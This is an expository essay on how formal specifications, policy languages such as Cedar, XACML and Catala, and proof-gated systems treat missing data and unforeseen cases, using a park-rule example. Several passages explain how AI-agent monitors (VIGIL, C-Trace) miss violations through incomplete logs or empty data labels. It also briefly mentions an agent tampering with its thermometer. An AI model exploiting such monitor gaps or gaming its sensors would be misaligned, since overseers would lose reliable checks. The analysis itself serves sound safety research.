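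These checks would help the council less than they help chip designers. A single van on the path is enough to make the give-way rule apply to something, so the checks miss the robots, which satisfy the rule only because its condition is false for them. The city could check each machine separately, but handcarts, bicycles and everything else that belongs in the park also satisfy the rule this way.

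### Treating what nobody can show as false

Databases and many rule languages use the closed-world assumption, under which a statement counts as false if it doesn't follow from the recorded facts. Passengers read a railway timetable the same way: if it lists no train at 3 a.m., they conclude that there isn't one. The inventory doesn't show that the drone has two wheels, so the drone does not count as a vehicle and may enter the park.

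The dispatcher's original design gives the opposite result. In classical logic, wheels(drone) is some unspecified number, so the verifier can prove neither that the drone is a vehicle nor that it isn't. Without a proof of ¬vehicle(drone), the dispatcher may not send it. A proof-gated system therefore blocks an action by default when the facts needed for the proof are missing. The closed-world assumption removes this safeguard by treating the blank entry as proof that the drone is not a vehicle.

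A good reason to make the assumption anyway is that a rule that something must never happen can pass only if the absence of a record counts as evidence that it didn't happen. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in a monitor for AI agents that use "skills", which are packages of third-party instructions and scripts. A language model translates a skill's documentation into formal rules, and a solver checks the agent's tool calls against them. A ban on network access holds if the record contains no network call.

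VIGIL treats missing details the same way. A rule's condition is false if it depends on an argument missing from the tool call or a term with no counterpart in the run. Under a VIGIL rule against sending machines with two or more wheels through the park, a call that omitted the wheel count would not match the prohibition, so the rule would not stop the drone.

All this depends on a complete record, which Li and colleagues assume. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 harmless runs. In one violation it missed, an agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the record contained neither. When Li and colleagues removed the component that recovers the arguments of commands, the share of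 violations caught fell from 95.8 to 63.9 percent, and false alarms rose from 10 to 16.2 percent of harmless runs.

VIGIL reports a clause of the specification as unsupported if it can't connect the clause to anything in the run. This is useful when a whole rule has nothing to apply to, but it would not help with the drone if other machines in the run had wheel counts, because VIGIL could then connect the rule to those machines.

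### Giving every function an answer

Cutler and colleagues proved properties of Cedar using Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean's main mathematical library, 1/0 equals 0. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, and division takes any two numbers. Proving that the divisor is nonzero every time one writes a fraction would be tedious, so the library defines division by zero as 0 and requires a nonzero divisor only in the theorems that need it. For example, the theorem that (a/b) × b = a requires b to be nonzero.

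Lean's convention for division by zero does not lead to a contradiction. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard defends it by pointing out that Lean's division is a slightly different function from ordinary division, and that the two agree wherever ordinary division is defined. This defence is sound in pure mathematics, but the numbers in a safety specification represent real quantities, and a dummy value can be mistaken for a favourable result.

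Suppose the city admits any machine that has caused fewer than one injury per 10,000 kilometres. A new robot that has never left the depot has travelled 0 kilometres and injured nobody. Its injury rate is 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, the best possible score, so the verifier accepts a proof that the robot meets the standard. The robot would get the same score if it had already injured a mechanic in the depot, because Lean evaluates any number divided by 0 as 0.

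A programmer who replaces blank wheel counts with 0 makes a similar choice and lets the drone in, while replacing them with 4 would keep it out. Lean also lets a function return an explicit "none" for a missing value, which forces the drafter to write down what should happen next. Cutler and colleagues considered having Cedar return a null value for attempts to read an attribute of an object that doesn't exist, but decided against it to avoid repeating what programmers call the "billion dollar mistake". Cedar raises an error instead.

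Cutler and colleagues were less strict about other operations on missing objects. If a rule tests whether an unregistered machine belongs to a group, Cedar returns false. They explain that this reduces the data an application must supply for each decision. So if the city replaced its wheel count with a list of vehicles, Cedar would treat every machine missing from the list as a non-vehicle, without raising an error.

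### Answering "unknown"

A logic can also have a third value, "unknown". In the logician Stephen Kleene's version, "false and unknown" is false, because the unknown part can't change the result, while "true and unknown" is unknown. A handcart with a blank wheel count is therefore not a vehicle, since it has no motor. The drone has a motor, so its blank wheel count leaves its status unknown.

Somebody still has to decide what to do when the answer is "unknown". SQL, the standard language for database queries, uses three-valued logic, but a search returns only the rows for which its condition is true. Because the drone's status is unknown, it is missing both from a search for machines that are vehicles and from a search for machines that are not. A gatekeeper would therefore let the drone in when working from a list of machines to exclude, and keep it out when working from a list of machines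 to admit.

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) describes an older language for access rules, in which one program evaluates the rules and returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, and another enforces the result. NotApplicable means that no rule applies to the request. Indeterminate means that the first program could not evaluate the rules, for example because an attribute was missing, the network failed or a rule divided by zero.

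If the city's only XACML rule denies entry to motorised machines with two or more wheels, the robot's result is NotApplicable. The drone's result is Indeterminate if the drafter marked the wheel count as a required attribute. If the wheel count is optional, the program receives an empty list, and the test for whether any value in it is at least 2 returns false. The drone's result is then also NotApplicable.

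A deny-biased enforcing program admits a machine only on Permit, so it keeps both machines out, while a permit-biased one refuses only on Deny, so it lets both in. The system designer who chooses the bias may therefore decide both cases without ever reading the park rule.

Turning every Indeterminate into a Deny is cautious, but it loses information. In a 2008 message to the OASIS committee, a member objected that nobody could then tell whether a denial was "real or potential". The member proposed returning Indeterminate together with the decision that the faulty rule might have produced. The ITU (2013) edition includes extended Indeterminate values of this kind and a "deny-unless-permit" method that returns only Permit or Deny.

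Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks make finer distinctions. They test a chatbot's answers against rules drawn from a company's documents. A language model translates the question and answer into logic, a solver compares them with the rules, and the service returns one or more of seven results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and the stated facts prove the claim. |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules. |
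| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts nobody has stated. |
| Impossible | The stated facts, or the rules themselves, are contradictory. |
| Translation ambiguous | Different translations of the text disagree. |
| Too complex | The solver cannot finish in the time allowed. |
| No translations | Some or all of the text has no counterpart in the rules' vocabulary. |

The claim that the drone may enter would be satisfiable, since it depends on the missing wheel count. The claim that the robot may enter would be valid if the text described the robot as having a motor and no wheels. But if the text also mentioned the robot's legs, the service could list that phrase as untranslated. This is valuable because it shows that somebody thought the legs were worth mentioning and that the rules have no term for them. The service only returns findings, so the application has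 to decide what to do with a valid claim and an untranslated phrase.

Runtime monitors, which watch a system while it operates, also often have a third verdict, but they need it because the system's future behavior is unknown. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart designed a logic in which a rule is true if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, false if none does, and otherwise inconclusive. A rule that the robot must return to the depot is inconclusive until it gets back, and a rule that it must never enter the playground is inconclusive for as long as it stays out. Neither verdict is due to doubt about whether the robot is a vehicle.

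The German highway project's two versions of "generally" come closer to a third value for doubtful meaning, but its drafters could provide for the doubt only because they knew about it. The park rule's drafters did not foresee any doubt about legs.

### Gaps and conflicts in Catala

The statute language Catala raises an error when the rules contradict each other or leave a gap. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed it around a common pattern in legislation, which states a general rule and then adds exceptions, sometimes much later in the text. A Catala program represents the pattern with a default expression:

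⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition for the general rule, and c is the general rule's result. The program evaluates the exceptions first, and there are four possible outcomes:

- If exactly one exception applies, the expression returns that exception's value.
- If two or more exceptions apply, it returns a conflict error.
- If no exception applies and j is true, it returns c.
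- If no exception applies and j is false, it returns an empty result.

Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate this with a simplified income tax. The general rate is 20 percent, households with an income of at most $10,000 pay 10 percent, and households with three or more children pay 15 percent:

⟨⟨income ≤ $10,000 :- 10%⟩, ⟨children ≥ 3 :- 15%⟩ | true :- 20%⟩

A household with $50,000 and one child pays 20 percent, and one with $8,000 and one child pays 10 percent. A household with $8,000 and four children meets both exceptions, so the program reports a conflict, even if both exceptions give the same rate. This expression never returns an empty result, because the condition for the general rate is always true. If the general rate covered only residents, the expression would return an empty result for a non-resident household with $50,000 and one child.

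Heydari and Leowald interpret a conflict as an ambiguity that calls for judgement, and an empty result as a gap in the statute. This interpretation is reasonable, and much more useful to an official than an unexplained "no". But Catala finds gaps only between the conditions that somebody wrote, and it hides some of those because it treats yes-or-no conditions as false unless a rule makes them true. Merigoux and colleagues chose this default because they take it to be how the law works. Other kinds of data have no default.

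The park rule is most naturally a yes-or-no condition. If the city declares a condition "excluded" and makes it true for motorised machines with two or more wheels, it is false for the robot, which goes in without any report of a gap. To get a report, the city would have to treat the decision as data with two values, "exclude" and "admit", and write a rule for each:

- exclude x if it has a motor and at least two wheels
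- admit x if it has no motor

The robot matches neither rule, so the result is empty. For the drone, the program stops with an error when it tries to read the missing wheel count.

Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat to find such problems before a program is used. It runs a Catala program on an example, records which conditions the example met, reverses one of them, and uses a solver to find a new example that fits the changed conditions. It repeats this until it has tried every path through the program or runs out of time. The Catala version of the French housing benefits is 19,655 lines long, including the text of the law, and CUTECat generated 186,390 tests for it in less than seven hours of processor time. CUTECat would report that the city's two rules leave a gap for the motorised machine without wheels, but it would not report a gap in the yes-or-no version.

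### The robot and the drone under five conventions

The table applies each convention to both machines. The city's intention and the facts about the machines are the same in every row.

| Convention | How it works in the park | Robot (motor, 0 wheels) | Drone (motor, wheel count blank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | The dispatcher needs a proof of ¬vehicle(x) | Permit | Refuse: neither answer has a proof |
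| Closed world | x is a vehicle only if the records show it | Permit | Permit |
| Dummy value | A blank wheel count becomes 0 | Permit | Permit |
| Three-valued logic | A blank wheel count is unknown | Permit | Report: unknown |
| Gap reporting | Separate rules admit and exclude, with no default | Report: no rule applies | Report: missing value |

Both courts in *McBoyle* gave reasons for their answers, but the drone's fate depends on how a programming language handles an empty field.

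The robot is the harder case because its record is complete. Four of the five conventions admit it and report no gap. The fifth reports a gap only because the drafters wrote a narrow rule for admission. If they had written "admit everything else", which is shorter and would have suited every machine they knew, the fifth would also have admitted the robot without reporting a gap.

### What Cedar does with a missing attribute

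Cedar shows how much can depend on small choices in drafting. Drafters can use it to control AI agents, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how to write rules for its AgentCore service that depend on the parameters of an agent's tool calls. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. According to Cedar's documentation, the answer is Deny unless some permit policy is true, and a single true forbid policy overrides every permit. Cutler and colleagues proved both properties in Lean.

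If a policy raises an error, for instance because it reads an attribute that isn't there, Cedar ignores that policy and decides on the basis of the others. The city could write its rule in two ways:

1. Permit every machine, and forbid any machine that has a motor and at least two wheels.
2. Permit every machine unless it has a motor and at least two wheels.

The two versions agree on every machine with a complete record, and both admit the robot. The drone's missing wheel count causes an error. In the first version, Cedar skips the forbid policy, so the general permission remains and the drone goes in. In the second version, Cedar skips the only permit policy, so the drone stays out.

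Cedar deliberately ignores a policy that produces an error. Its source code contains a test with a general permit policy and a forbid policy that reads a missing attribute, and the expected answer is Allow. According to a comment in the code, the developers debated other ways of handling errors. Those have drawbacks too. If any error led to a refusal, one badly written policy could lock every user out of an application.

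One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) works through a more realistic failure. A company permits connections to its servers but forbids them to the administrators' server unless an attribute shows that the request came through the administrators' network. The software includes this attribute only when the request did come that way. For any other request the attribute is missing, so the forbid policy fails with an error and Cedar allows the connection. The response records the error, and one suggested remedy is to override an Allow whenever there are errors.

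Cedar's validator can catch the mistake earlier. If the drafters declare which attributes are optional, the validator flags any policy that reads one without first checking that it exists. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) states that policies which pass will never cause run-time type errors, as long as requests match the declaration. But the drafters still have to decide how the policy should treat a machine with no wheel count. The usual correction is the condition "has a wheel count, and the count is at least 2". This is false for the drone, so the city's forbid policy doesn't apply and the drone still goes in. To keep it out, the drafters would have to forbid motorised machines that either have no wheel count or have at least two wheels.

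### Three versions of the same rules

Engineers also compare formal versions of the same rules to check the software that enforces them. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) does this for C-Trace, a monitor that checks an AI agent's tool calls and messages against four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation. The agent needs consent before it processes personal data, unless an exemption applies. It may use data only for declared purposes, may not process more than it needs, and may not disclose a person's data after that person asks for it to be erased.

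Kahani and colleagues wrote these rules in Python for the live monitor, in a policy language called Rego for auditors, and in a temporal logic as a formal reference. The Python and temporal-logic versions gave the same verdicts on all 400 generated runs (320 attacks and 80 ordinary conversations), and the Python and Rego versions agreed on 720 of 720 runs (640 attacks and 80 ordinary conversations). This is strong evidence that the live monitor follows the rules as its designers understood them, but it provides no evidence about cases they didn't consider. Every attack belonged to one of four families, each aimed at one of the four rules.

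A proof of equivalence has the same limit. Cedar's analysis tools can use a solver to search for a request on which two sets of policies differ. *How We Built Cedar* explains that the sets are equivalent if the solver proves no such request exists. Equivalent versions of the two-wheel definition would all admit the robot.

Working from the original text can reveal ambiguity that comparing the encodings does not. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the articles of the regulation, without their formal rules, and asked it to label 251 violations. It agreed with the project's own test in 88 percent of cases overall, but in only 71 percent of those about consent. They attribute the lower agreement to real ambiguity about when an agent needs consent. They describe their formal rules as "one reasonable reading" of the law, and all three encodings share that reading.

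To avoid vacuous results, the C-Trace evaluation gave the agents tools that could actually commit each violation, since otherwise a rule might pass only because the attack was impossible. Some results were still vacuous. In three of the 32 combinations of agent, attack and prompt type, C-Trace let through no violations, but the agent never committed the violation even without a monitor.

The rules can also pass vacuously. C-Trace first runs an extractor that labels each message or tool call with the categories of personal data in it, such as email addresses or health information. The consent rule then applies to every category on the label, so if the label is empty, the rule is true. Kahani and colleagues measured the effect of missing categories by deleting them at random. With complete labels, no violations got through. With 10 percent of categories missing, up to 12 percent of violations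 got through, depending on the agent and the attack, and with half missing, up to 60 percent did.

A kind of data that nobody had listed would be treated like a deleted category. Suppose a shop's agent began to pass on recordings of how customers walk, which can identify a person. If the extractor had no category for them, the label would be empty and the consent rule would pass in all three languages. C-Trace would block a new purpose, however, because it accepts only listed purposes. For example, it would block the call if a user asked the agent to send data to an analytics service and the shop had not declared analytics as a purpose.

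Kahani and colleagues recommend that a monitor refuse when a category is ambiguous. This is sensible, but it works only if the extractor detects the ambiguity. Their extractor uses a fixed set of text patterns, and it gives personal data that matches none of them the same empty label as a message with no personal data.

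## When the world model has no place for the case

The cargo robot navigates by ultrasonic range-finders, whose pulses dogs can hear but people can't. The city's specification now also requires that no delivery injure anyone, and the dispatcher has submitted a proof that this one won't. As the robot comes round a bend, a guide dog bolts, and its owner falls and breaks a wrist. The robot is ten metres away, walking at the permitted speed.

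The verifier correctly checked the proof against the city's world model, in which a machine can injure people only by running into them. The delivery was safe in that model.

### Unknown values and missing variables

The engineers built the model from variables such as the position and speed of each machine and person, and whether the path is wet. If the moisture sensor fails, the verifier can require a proof that covers both wet and dry paths. The delivery drone's missing wheel count was similar, since the inventory at least had a field for it.

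The accident with the dog comes from a different kind of gap. The model has a variable for injury, but it leaves out the process that leads from a sound to a fall, and it has no variable for a dog's fear. If the council wanted to protect dogs from distress for their own sake, the engineers would have to extend the model before anyone could write the rule, because a specification can only use the model's terms. The existing specification therefore neither forbids nor permits frightening a dog. In practice the dispatcher is free to do it, because it has to prove only what the specification requires. That proof needs no facts about dogs, so their absence from the model doesn't block it.

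Pure software has such gaps too. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. But the programmer would need a model of someone else's database server, including its undiscovered faults, to prove that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger one of those faults.

### A theorem about unawareness

Economists have tried to represent such gaps because people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe someone who has a house built and never thinks of the city regulations that rule out the planned driveway. This person doesn't know about the regulations and doesn't know that they don't know about them.

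The usual way to model knowledge starts with a state space, a set of complete descriptions of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which the path is wet, and an agent knows an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues ask whether such a model can also include events of which the agent is unaware. They propose three axioms:

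- An agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it is true, and does not know that they don't know it.
- An agent never knows that they are unaware of a particular event. (They may well know that there is something they have missed.)
- An agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

For the proof, suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of an event E. By the third axiom, the agent is unaware of being unaware of E. By the first, the agent doesn't know that they don't know that they are unaware of E. But the second axiom implies that "the agent does not know that they are unaware of E" is true in every state, so the agent fails to know something that is true in every state. Economists usually assume that agents know everything that is true in every state, and if so, the agent cannot be unaware of anything.

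Weakening the assumption doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues also try requiring only that an agent who is aware of a possibility knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it rains, it rains". Then an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. They trace this result to two features of standard models. Every statement is either true or false in each state, and whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They suggest adding "subjective" states, which describe the world as the agent sees it and in which some statements are neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a generalized model that allows unawareness by using several state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others.

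Fritz and Lederman (2015) argue in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* that the earlier paper's title claims too much. That paper's proof needs the three axioms to hold in every state, including those included only to describe what the agent considers possible. If the axioms need to hold only in states that represent real situations, a standard model with three states allows an agent to be unaware of something. Fritz and Lederman also distinguish three meanings of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. The dispatcher's gap resembles a lack of concepts.

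The theorem matters if engineers try to handle omitted variables by having the verifier flag whatever it is unaware of. Suppose the agent's knowledge is defined as what the verifier can prove. In a small enough model, the verifier can prove everything that is true in every state, so it meets the assumption economists usually make about knowledge. If the three axioms also hold throughout, the verifier is not unaware of any event in the model, so it has nothing to flag. A richer kind of model could describe a dispatcher that has no idea of ultrasound, but the engineers would have to think of ultrasound first to write it. None of this makes a proof checker unsound, and the theorem doesn't show how many variables a model leaves out.

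Engineers can still make a more modest repair by building into the world model the assumption that it leaves something out, without specifying what. Similarly, one of Fritz and Lederman's models contains an agent who knows that she is unaware of something but doesn't know of any particular thing that she is unaware of it. The assumption gives engineers a reason for caution but doesn't identify what to be cautious about.

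### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lights, according to a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board's full findings are in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

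The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Smart Cities Dive, the board found that the software did not predict that she would cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. It kept changing her label, for instance between "vehicle" and "other", so it could not work out her path. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her until the crash but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian", according to the board's presentation, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News.

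Anybody who saw Herzberg would have called her a pedestrian. The case could have been foreseen, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day, but the designers of Uber's car had not provided for it. The car was not proof-gated, but a verifier could have accepted a proof that it would avoid every pedestrian if the proof assumed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. The failure came partly from unstable labelling, which is a problem with classifiers, and partly from the rule for predicting where a person would go.

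Other safeguards were also weak. Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, that Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one in the five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber changed its software extensively after the crash and told the board that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. That is a large improvement, but the case was known by then, so success on it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unanticipated one.

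In December, the NTSB (2019) recommended, among other measures, that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), require companies that test such vehicles to submit safety self-assessments (NHTSA, 2020). Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. These reports can alert other companies to a missing case, but only after someone has encountered it.

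### Letting people move anywhere

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI address gaps like the one in Tempe with a world model that can allow a set of behaviours for each person, without having to predict what that person will do. The verifier must then check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for people and other very complex systems, since an accurate model of human behaviour would be as hard to audit as the AI it was meant to check. The technique is a form of over-approximation, in which the model includes more possibilities than can really occur so that anything it rules out is impossible.

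In the park, the engineers could assume that anybody may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Suppose the robot takes one second to stop and travels 1 metre while stopping. A person could come 3 metres closer in that time, so the robot must start braking whenever anybody is within 4 metres. The engineers don't have to predict where people will walk. If Uber's software had applied a similar assumption to every moving object, whatever its label, it would have had to allow for Herzberg's path from the start.

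As a result, the robot spends much of its day standing still. On a path 3 metres wide, it can never pass anybody. A car that allowed for every possible step by everybody on the pavement could barely drive down a street. The engineers will want to narrow the set, perhaps by assuming that people keep to the right, and each time they do, they add an assumption like the one about crosswalks.

Over-approximation can cover causes that nobody thought of. If the frightened dog had dragged its owner towards the robot at 2 metres per second, the proof would still have held, because it allowed for that movement whatever the cause. A sprinter would break the assumption, but the engineers could raise the speed limit in the model and check the proof again. In the accident, however, the owner fell where they stood, and in the model only collisions injure people, so allowing wider ranges for position and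 speed would not have helped. Allowing for injury without a collision whenever a machine was near would have helped, but somebody would have had to decide how near, and on a busy morning the verifier would then have rejected almost every delivery.

A much more ambitious approach would be to derive the model from the laws of physics. Such a model would include both the ultrasound and the dog, since both are physical processes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense. The drafters would also face a harder version of an earlier problem, because their specification would have to pick out an injured person, or a frightened dog, from a description of particles.

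### Where the error rate would come from

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. They give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for a guarantee over n steps, where ε is the model's error probability per step, so a guarantee over many steps requires a very small ε. If the dispatcher takes one step per second, it takes ten thousand steps in just under three hours.

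| Error probability per step (ε) | Steps (n) | Guarantee, (1 − ε)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 37% |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | about 99% |
| 0.000001 | 31.5 million (one year) | less than one in a trillion |
| 0.0000000003 | 31.5 million (one year) | about 99% |

These are lower limits, and an error in the model does not necessarily hurt anybody. Still, a useful one-year guarantee needs an error rate of about three in ten billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish a rate that low.

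Experience is one source of evidence about the error rate. If a model has made no errors in N steps, a standard rule of thumb puts the rate below 3/N with 95 percent confidence. Five weeks without an error would support the second row of the table, but supporting the last row would take about 300 years. The rule also assumes that future steps resemble past ones, which stops being true when a new kind of machine arrives. The engineers can count only the errors that their records reveal, and they would miss the one on the morning of the accident because the log would record that the robot walked where the model predicted and touched nobody.

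The errors may not be evenly spread either. A missing variable may have no effect for years and then affect every step the robot takes near a dog, which a constant error rate per step describes badly. The formula treats ε as the chance of an error at each step, given that there has been none so far. If ε is only an average over all possible runs, errors in different runs could fall at different steps, and the best general bound is 1 − nε, which is zero for the first row of the table.

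Engineers could also spread their belief over many candidate models and require the specification to hold in all of them, or in enough of them to cover nearly all of the belief. As data come in, belief shifts towards the candidates that predict well. This works when one candidate is roughly right. If none of them mentions ultrasound, new data only move belief from one incomplete model to another. The engineers can hold back some probability for "none of these", but they have to choose the amount by judgement, and the final guarantee can be no more reliable than that judgement.

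Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need a world that is predictable enough to model. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks accurate models are impossible, but accidents can happen without planning, and people may not be able to audit an accurate model inside a neural network. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, though this is true only of the assumptions somebody wrote down. An auditor who reads that only collisions cause injuries may think of an exception. This is a real advantage over a system with no written model, but it depends on the auditor thinking of the exception.

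### The argument over viruses

One of the clearest disagreements between critics and supporters of guaranteed-safe AI about these limits concerns machines that synthesize DNA. Supporters hope for a machine with a proof that it will not make anything dangerous. Critics reply that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell.

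Supporters answer that a guarantee needs a sound model, but the model can be far from exact. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check that no pair could let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a human body. Engineers already work with rough models. One table-tennis robot learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. It later beat all the beginners it played and about half of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones.

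The supporters have the stronger argument on precision. But critics point out that DNA can do harm in more than one way, for instance if someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a human cell. A model of surface proteins cannot represent that. The proof would support the claim that this virus will not enter cells by the modeled route, but concluding that the sequence is harmless would require a further premise that the verifier never checked.

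The two sides agree more about where to use the method. Supporters recommend it for scientifically well-understood fields, such as electrical grids, and not for chatbots. In the thesis for the ARIA programme, Dalrymple asks for applications that are "known in principle" and not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, although the thesis also lists robots in human environments as an area to explore. Supporters also want software that monitors for departures from the model. One critic finds this odd, since a real guarantee would make such a monitor pointless. The objection fails if the guarantee is relative to a model, because the monitor detects when the model no longer fits.

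### New categories and old goals

After the accident, the engineers will want to add dogs and ultrasound to the model. Dalrymple planned for such additions. The thesis rejects a fixed ontology, meaning a single list of the kinds of things in the world and their possible relations. It proposes a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can write and extend many such lists. One of its research questions is how to track changes to the kinds themselves as well as to the data, much as programmers do with code. The framework would also have to handle possibilities that nobody can assign a probability to. All this would make it easier to add a new kind of thing once somebody has noticed that it is missing.

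AI could notice some of these cases. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for agents that revise their world models as they work. A delivery agent in a warehouse discovers a shortcut it has seldom used. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the agent has never met the forklifts that drive there. In Delgrange's design, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified because the agent has little data on it. This would work well for places the agent has rarely visited, because it can count its visits. It would have helped less in the park, where the robot had perhaps walked the same path a hundred times before it met a guide dog.

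Delgrange proposes that a language model handle entirely new situations by writing a new world model as a short program. A verifier tests the program against the specification before the agent tries it out and gathers more data. The program could introduce a variable that the old model lacked. But the verifier can test only whether the program satisfies the specification, so the agent has to learn from dogs whether they fear the robot. The language model may also rewrite the specification, for instance when a blocked corridor makes the original task impossible. The city would then need to know who approved the new rule.

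The old rule may not make sense in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, which would leave the goal undefined. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid this problem, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because people care about the temperature of the room, and an agent that cares only about readings might tamper with the thermometer.

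De Blanc's alternative is an algorithm that translates each state of the new model into the state or mixture of states in the old model that behaves most like it. The agent applies the old goal to the translation. To find the closest match, the algorithm looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about movements and observations as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The translation matches the two right-hand ends, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

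The middle cell of the new corridor has no counterpart in the old one. The best translation that de Blanc's program found in ten runs splits it almost equally between the second and third old cells. This did no harm, because the goal gave no value to either of them. But if the agent had a rule never to enter the second cell, the same translation would make the middle cell forbidden to a degree of 0.503. The algorithm derives this figure from how the cells behave, without any information about why the second cell was forbidden. If the reason was a hole in the floor, someone would have to check where the hole is in the new corridor.

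## Terms whose meaning is learned from examples

After the accident with the guide dog, the engineers stop trying to define "vehicle" by counting wheels. They collect 20,000 photographs of machines, pay people to label each one "vehicle" or "not a vehicle", and train a neural network to reproduce their labels. The rule is still written in logic, and the dispatcher still needs a proof of ¬vehicle(x), but the network's output now determines which machines count as vehicles. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale this is level 4, logic combined with learned concepts. The approach is attractive because most people find it much easier to recognize a vehicle than to define one.

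### What the proof takes for granted

Suppose the dispatcher wants to send the cargo robot through the park. The network processes a photograph of the robot and returns a score between 0 and 1, which is higher for machines that resemble the vehicles in the training set. The robot scores 0.31, below the engineers' cut-off of 0.5, so the software records ¬vehicle(robot) as a fact. The verifier uses this as a premise and accepts the proof.

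Under the two-wheel definition, an official could read in the proof that the robot was admitted because it has no wheels, and could object. The new proof contains only the network's conclusion. Engineers can prove some properties of the network, such as that darkening the photograph slightly would not change the answer. But to prove that its answers match the meaning of "vehicle", they would need a formal definition to compare them with, and they trained the network because they had no good one.

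Examples also leave new cases unsettled, as the familiar machines left 4,096 possible definitions. Two networks that agree on all 20,000 photographs can disagree about the robot because their training started from different random settings. A judge who extends a word to a new case usually has to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. The network also extends "vehicle" whenever it classifies an unfamiliar machine, but the record of that classification looks the same as the record for a handcart.

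*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes the same thing in language models. "Ambiguity collapse" occurs when a model is given a term with several legitimate readings and settles on one, bypassing the ways in which people normally argue about meaning. Some of the cases this hides fall between two categories, and others fit none. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", after a new law prohibited such books. The paper notes that the Bible is a borderline case, but a librarian who receives a "yes" or "no" can't tell that from the answer.

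They accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. The dispatcher also has to pick one, since the robot either goes in or stays out. But picking one loses the information that there was a choice. Keeping the score of 0.31 would preserve some of that information, but a blurred photograph of a van could get the same score, and networks sometimes give extreme scores to things unlike anything in their training data.

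### How people apply the park rule

The labels come from people, whose answers depend on how someone asks the question. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, tested how far a rule's text and its purpose each affect whether people think someone has broken it. Overall, the text mattered more, but the rule's moral purpose affected the answers when conditions favoured a spontaneous judgment, while people kept closer to the text when conditions favoured analysis. If the city pays its labellers by the photograph and they hurry, it may train a different concept of "vehicle" than if they had taken their time.

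Two methods American judges use to find a word's ordinary meaning are looking in a dictionary and searching large collections of text for common uses. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) compared the results of both methods with the judgments of roughly 1,300 people, including law students and 98 United States judges, on words such as "vehicle". Neither method reliably matched people's judgments. Dictionary definitions tended to produce broad readings, much as they did for the appeals court that counted an aeroplane as a vehicle in *McBoyle*. Data on common usage pointed towards typical examples.

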